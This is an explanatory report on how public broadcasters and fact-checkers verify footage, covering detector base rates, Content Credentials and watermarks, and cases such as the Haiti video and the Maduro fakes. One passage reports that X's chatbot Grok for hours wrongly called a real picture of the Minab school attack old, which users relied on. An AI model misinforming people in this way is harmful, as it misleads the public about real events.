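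In a 2025 survey of 72 plugin users, the video detector scored 3.22 out of 5 and the image detector 3.44. The highest-rated tool, at 4.44, extracts still frames from a video so that journalists can search for earlier copies, and does not detect AI-generated content.

### How many alarms are right?

Even when a detector has low error rates, most of the clips it flags can be genuine. In a hypothetical newsroom that receives 1,000 clips, 20 of them fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips would flag 18 fakes and 49 genuine clips.

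- fakes flagged: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- genuine clips flagged: 0.05 × 980 = 49
- share of alarms that are right: 18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

In Viginum's test, 93% of the alarms from the multi-generator version of B-Free were correct, but half of the pictures were fake. If only 2% had been fake, as in the invented newsroom, about 21% of its alarms would have been correct.

A newsroom can avoid much of the problem by testing only material it already has reason to doubt. If half of those clips were fake, about 95% of the hypothetical detector's alarms would be correct. Media organisations' editorial guidelines generally advise against relying on a detector alone, according to Teyssou and colleagues.

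AFP followed this approach in January 2025, when a picture of an Oscar statuette in a burned-out house spread on X during the Los Angeles wildfires. The plugin's image detector gave a 95% likelihood that AI had generated it. The fact-checkers also found a visible watermark in the bottom right corner that pointed to an AI tool. They cited GetReal Labs, a company that investigates deepfakes, which concluded that someone had probably made the picture with Google's Gemini and edited it in Photoshop. The watermark was a different kind of evidence, but the detector and GetReal may have picked up some of the same traces, so their results are not necessarily independent.

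### Joining detection and provenance

Since August 2025, the plugin's image detector has also displayed Content Credentials when a file contains them. If they show that an image was generated with Firefly, for instance, the user sees a warning and does not have to rely on the detector's score.

AFP has gone further with its own photographs, working with the watermarking company IMATAG and the camera maker Nikon on a system described by Hoffmann and colleagues. A Nikon camera signs the picture, and AFP stores this original with its manifest. The editors receive a copy without the manifest. After editing, IMATAG adds an invisible watermark that links the copy to the stored original, and AFP distributes the watermarked copy.

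A fact-checker who finds the picture online can upload it to the plugin, which uses the watermark to fetch the signed original, much as the EBU's find-my-c2pa prototype does. AFP used this method successfully during the 2024 US elections. Because no manifest records the editing, the fact-checker has to compare the two versions by eye and judge whether the edits changed the picture's meaning. If the plugin finds no watermark, the picture may come from someone else, or the watermark may not have survived.

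The EBU has built prototypes that sign the results of checks. One uses the Database of Known Fakes, which is run by the software company Ontotext and lets users search about 190,000 claims that fact-checkers have reviewed. The EBU's engineers put AFP's conclusions about the Oscar picture into a manifest and attached it to the image. Anyone who received this copy could read the fact-check and confirm that nobody had changed it.

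People spreading a fake are unlikely to share a copy that labels it as fake, so the prototype would help most if other software could recognise an unlabelled copy and look up the fact-check in the database. When AFP tested the database's existing image search, the search did not always find every fact-check of a picture. Another weakness is that the database would sign with its own key, while the manifest names AFP as the author. The signature would show that the database vouched for the text, but readers would have to rely on the database's claim that AFP wrote it.

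Two further prototypes sign the output of tools. In the first, the frame-extraction tool records which video a still came from and at what moment. The tool also uses AI to sharpen faces, and AFP's evaluators worried that the synthetic image detector might flag a sharpened face from a real video as AI-generated. In one test, a fact-checker ran a still of the Princess of Wales through the detector, and the score stayed below 0.70. The record could help prevent such a mistake if it also noted the sharpening.

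The second prototype signs the estimates of a tool that guesses where a photo was taken. For a picture of Stockholm, it would store the estimated coordinates, the tool's 61% confidence, its version number and the time of the analysis. Fact-checkers could then reuse the result without running the tool again, and a later version could add its own estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues propose the same method for detectors, but leave developers to decide what to show when results for similar pictures conflict.

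## How do Eurovision News and EBU members verify footage together?

Eurovision News passes footage from one broadcaster to many others. If it describes a clip wrongly, newsrooms in dozens of countries may repeat the mistake the same evening, so it has to check material before sending it out. One good check also saves the other newsrooms from doing the same work. The EBU has run Eurovision News Spotlight, a network for fact-checkers, since April 2025, but its news staff were checking eyewitness video long before that.

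### Eyewitness video before 2025

In 2017 Eurovision News staff were running a User Generated Content Verification Network. They searched social media for newsworthy video, checked that it was authentic and got permission for members to use it. That July they renamed the network the Eurovision Social Newswire, according to the EBU's *Online verification network gets new name following expansion* (2017). When news broke, they alerted more than 300 people through Slack and WhatsApp.

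By November 2019 the newswire had over 2,000 users. According to the EBU's *The Eurovision News Exchange Social Newswire* (2019), it had verified and cleared more than 40,000 videos and pictures since February 2017, or roughly 40 a day. Each item came with the date and place of filming, some context and the owner's permission. Members could ask the team to check a clip and often helped answer one another's requests.

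This takes a lot of labour. At an event in Sarajevo in 2018, 60 journalists from 31 members set up a temporary newsroom and cleared just over 370 items in three days, or about two per person per day. They were also there to learn, so an experienced team would probably work faster.

The newswire also published fact-checks. In 2024 it examined a video that people were sharing as evidence of cannibalism during the unrest in Haiti. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online, led to a longer version from November 2021. Two filmmakers said it showed a gang member in the Artibonite Valley, which the newswire could not confirm, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *The Haiti 'cannibalism' hoax*. But the date alone showed that the video was unrelated to the events of 2024.

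### Another video from Haiti

Hoffmann and colleagues reprint the full text of the BBC's signed fact-check from March 2024, which shows the usual steps in more detail. The video joins two clips. The first shows people fleeing through the Grand Cemetery in Port-au-Prince, and the second shows the aftermath of an incident at a police station in Cabaret, about 20 km to the north.

BBC Verify's journalists traced the cemetery clip to TikTok, where someone had first uploaded it at 12:50 local time on Saturday 2 March. An earlier copy would have shown that the clip was old. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the clip was new, because a clip can circulate privately before anyone posts it publicly.

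They then identified the location by matching gravestones, a large tree and other landmarks to images on Google Maps. The direction of the shadows indicated that it was morning, which fits an upload just after midday. The shadows couldn't show which morning, so the date still depended on the upload.

The police station clip came from a Facebook post on the evening of 3 March, and the journalists found no earlier version. They matched the signs on the building to online pictures and to a UN press release from 2018, when the station opened.

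These checks covered only the pictures. The BBC published its account on 4 March and did not correct it for the added gunfire until 28 March. The signed text says "most" of the gunfire was added, while the correction in BBC News' *Transparency tool launched by BBC Verify* says "some". The BBC rewrote its captions but left the rating at "Verified", five out of five, even though the same text says the audio is not verified. One rating for the whole video can't show that the pictures are genuine but the soundtrack is doctored.

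The Haiti story was part of the BBC's first trial of Content Credentials, according to BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust*. Someone who saved the video before 28 March may therefore still have a copy with a valid signature and the mistaken account, and the correction will not change that copy.

### Eurovision News Spotlight

Eurovision News Spotlight began with 18 public broadcasters, according to the EBU (2025). It took over the Alliance for Facts, a project that Radio France had coordinated with France Télévisions, France Médias Monde, TV5Monde and the French audiovisual archive INA. Spotlight now lists 30 newsrooms in 19 countries, including RTÉ in Ireland, TVP in Poland and Suspilne in Ukraine. Ten of the 30 are French or German, and none is from Italy, Greece or Romania.

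Members use a members-only platform to discuss circulating false claims and new tools every day, and some work together on larger investigations. Newsrooms can also reuse findings, as DW did in January 2026 when it cited Spotlight in telling readers that some images of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro's arrest were fake.

Most training takes place in free online sessions with the EBU Academy, where journalists explain their own recent cases. In a 2025 session, journalists from the Swedish broadcaster SVT explained how they had used facial recognition and digital forensics to prove that people had named the wrong man as the driver in a Liverpool hit-and-run, according to Eurovision News Spotlight (2025). The EBU Academy's *Eurovision News SPOTLIGHT* describes the sessions as monthly, but they are now quarterly. The network also meets in person once a year, most recently in Brussels in March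 2026.

Spotlight publishes fact-checks, investigations and newsletters on an open website. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Sitemap* for 2025 lists about 150 posts, including nearly 90 after the launch announcement, or about ten a month. Between 6 May and 23 October 2026 the site published only 12, or about two a month, according to Eurovision News Spotlight. Some were substantial, such as an investigation of fake accounts in European news outlets' comment sections and a map of six months of sabotage, drone flights and other incidents linked to Russia. Outsiders cannot tell whether the private exchange has also slowed.

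There are no public figures for how many fact-checks members share, how often other newsrooms use them or how much time this saves. Eurovision News Spotlight's *2025 in review* comes closest to claiming an effect. Members had documented advertisements in which an Israeli state agency encouraged people to vote for Israel in the Eurovision Song Contest, and news reports mentioned this work when the organisers later announced reforms. This does not show that the work caused the reforms, and the EBU runs the contest itself. DW calls collaboration with Spotlight and with the German broadcaster ARD's fact-checkers "key" to its work in 2025, but does not measure the benefit.

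### Two fakes from 2026

On 3 January 2026 Donald Trump announced that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro. Photographs that seemed to show Maduro with armed guards at an airfield spread online before Trump released any official picture. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) describes how the network checked them.

The most widely shared picture looked like a photograph of a television screen with a news ticker. AI is harder to detect in such a picture, so the journalists found a clearer copy and ran it through Google's detector for its SynthID watermark. The detector found the watermark only in small areas. Someone had apparently added grain and a date stamp, which can hide the watermark. Sharper pictures on Instagram gave a much clearer result, with watermarks across large areas.

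The journalists also compared the aircraft and the guards' insignia with verified reports. The aircraft had odd landing gear, the patches on the uniforms matched no known unit and the hands were distorted, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Dispatch* (2026). Trump later published a photo of Maduro in a grey tracksuit, which he was not wearing in the fakes.

The SynthID watermark decided the case, and it is stronger evidence than an ordinary detector's score because Google's software deliberately put it there. But SynthID can't identify pictures from other companies' generators, and it can miss the watermark in a damaged copy. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity outside the network, got a warning from Google for only some versions of one fake.

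The verdict on the television picture is slightly less certain. Google's watermark can mean that AI generated a picture or only altered it, so a retouched photograph could also have a few small marked areas. The tracksuit isn't conclusive either, because Maduro could have changed clothes. Spotlight's verdict therefore relies partly on the aircraft and the insignia. Spotlight did not reach a verdict on some other pictures, which showed Maduro on a plane in more formal clothes.

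In April 2026 a gunman stormed a security area at the Washington Hilton during the White House correspondents' dinner. A video then spread that seemed to show him running past a metal detector while guards aimed at him. VerificaRTVE, the Spanish broadcaster's fact-checking team, found that an agent's hat and jacket changed partway through and that the lettering on police jackets was gibberish. The video also had a visible watermark from CapCut, an editing app with AI features.

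An X user said he had used AI to "enhance" the hotel's blurry security footage and that the software had apparently added some false details. Nobody confirmed that he made the video, but its errors show that AI altered it. The fact-checkers were right to explain that it came from real footage, because calling it simply "fake" could have suggested that the gunman never ran past the guards.

Eurovision News Spotlight (2026) published this check four days after the shooting, together with findings from four other members. SVT, for instance, had spoken to a colleague of a journalist accused of stealing wine from the dinner in a video with more than 10 million views. The colleague said their company had paid for the bottles.

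### Where shared checking falls short

Even a quick check may be too slow to stop fakes from spreading. Spotlight members exposed the Maduro fakes hours before Trump released his photo, but the fakes still drew millions of views across Europe and public figures shared them, as Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien reported in *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* (2026).

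Fact-checks also spread poorly between languages. According to Annie Lab (2026), a Hong Kong fact-checking project, several Taiwanese news outlets published an AI-generated picture of Maduro in a prison cell two months after the fact-checkers Colombia Check had exposed it. The Taiwanese reports appeared in March 2026. EBU members can share a finding privately, but someone still has to write it up for each audience. RTVE and the Belgian broadcasters RTBF and VRT each published their own articles about fakes related to the attack on Venezuela.

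The EBU gives no staff numbers for Spotlight. Its review of 2025 credits 35 contributors, many of them from member newsrooms, but one journalist, Maria Flannery, wrote or co-wrote 10 of the 12 posts from May to October 2026. The public output may depend heavily on a very small team.

Journalists can't trace a video's first upload if it happened in a private chat, and governments can restrict access to much of what is posted elsewhere. In June 2025, when internet access in Iran was limited, members had to rely heavily on geolocation, which means working out where an image was taken by comparing it with maps and satellite images. According to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, they compared Israeli military video with Google Earth. During an Iranian internet blackout in early 2026, an EBU journalist showed members in a training session how she had verified footage from an overflowing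 morgue in Tehran.

Fact-checkers must also defend real footage. At the start of the US and Israeli war with Iran in 2026, an attack on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed at least 168 people. Social media users accused RTVE and other outlets of publishing a fake picture of the destruction. Many relied on Grok, the chatbot built into X, which for hours wrongly described the picture as old. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that VerificaRTVE, RTVE's own fact-checking team, confirmed that the picture was real. The check was sound, but people who already distrusted RTVE had little reason to accept its own team's verdict.

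### The case for working together

At Spotlight's launch, Florent Latrive of Radio France argued that public broadcasters cannot face false information alone and need training, tools and international help to deal with local threats, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *EBU launches fact-checking network to combat misinformation and support trusted news*.

The Austrian broadcaster ORF began an investigation after one of its newsreaders appeared in a deepfake advertisement on Facebook. Its journalists found a network of bot accounts selling bogus supplements and medicines across Europe, using trusted news presenters from each region and a different "doctor" for each country. A broadcaster that looked only at its own country's version could easily miss the wider scheme. Many of the advertisements were still online when ORF presented the case in Eurovision News Spotlight's *Spotlight Review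 #15* (2026).

Members also worked together to locate the school in the Minab attack. Satellite images showed it near two Revolutionary Guard buildings with signs in Farsi, and eyewitness videos helped confirm the area. This evidence did not show who had carried out the attack.

Agreement between newsrooms is less reassuring when they all use the same tool. Spotlight and Full Fact both relied on Google's watermark in the Maduro case, so their shared verdict was not fully independent. Members can also pass on a mistake as easily as a good check. An experienced team at the BBC took more than three weeks to correct the Haiti soundtrack, and if other newsrooms had trusted its "Verified" rating, they would have broadcast the false gunfire too. Members would be better protected if a second newsroom checked important footage by a different method, although that would reduce the time saved by sharing.
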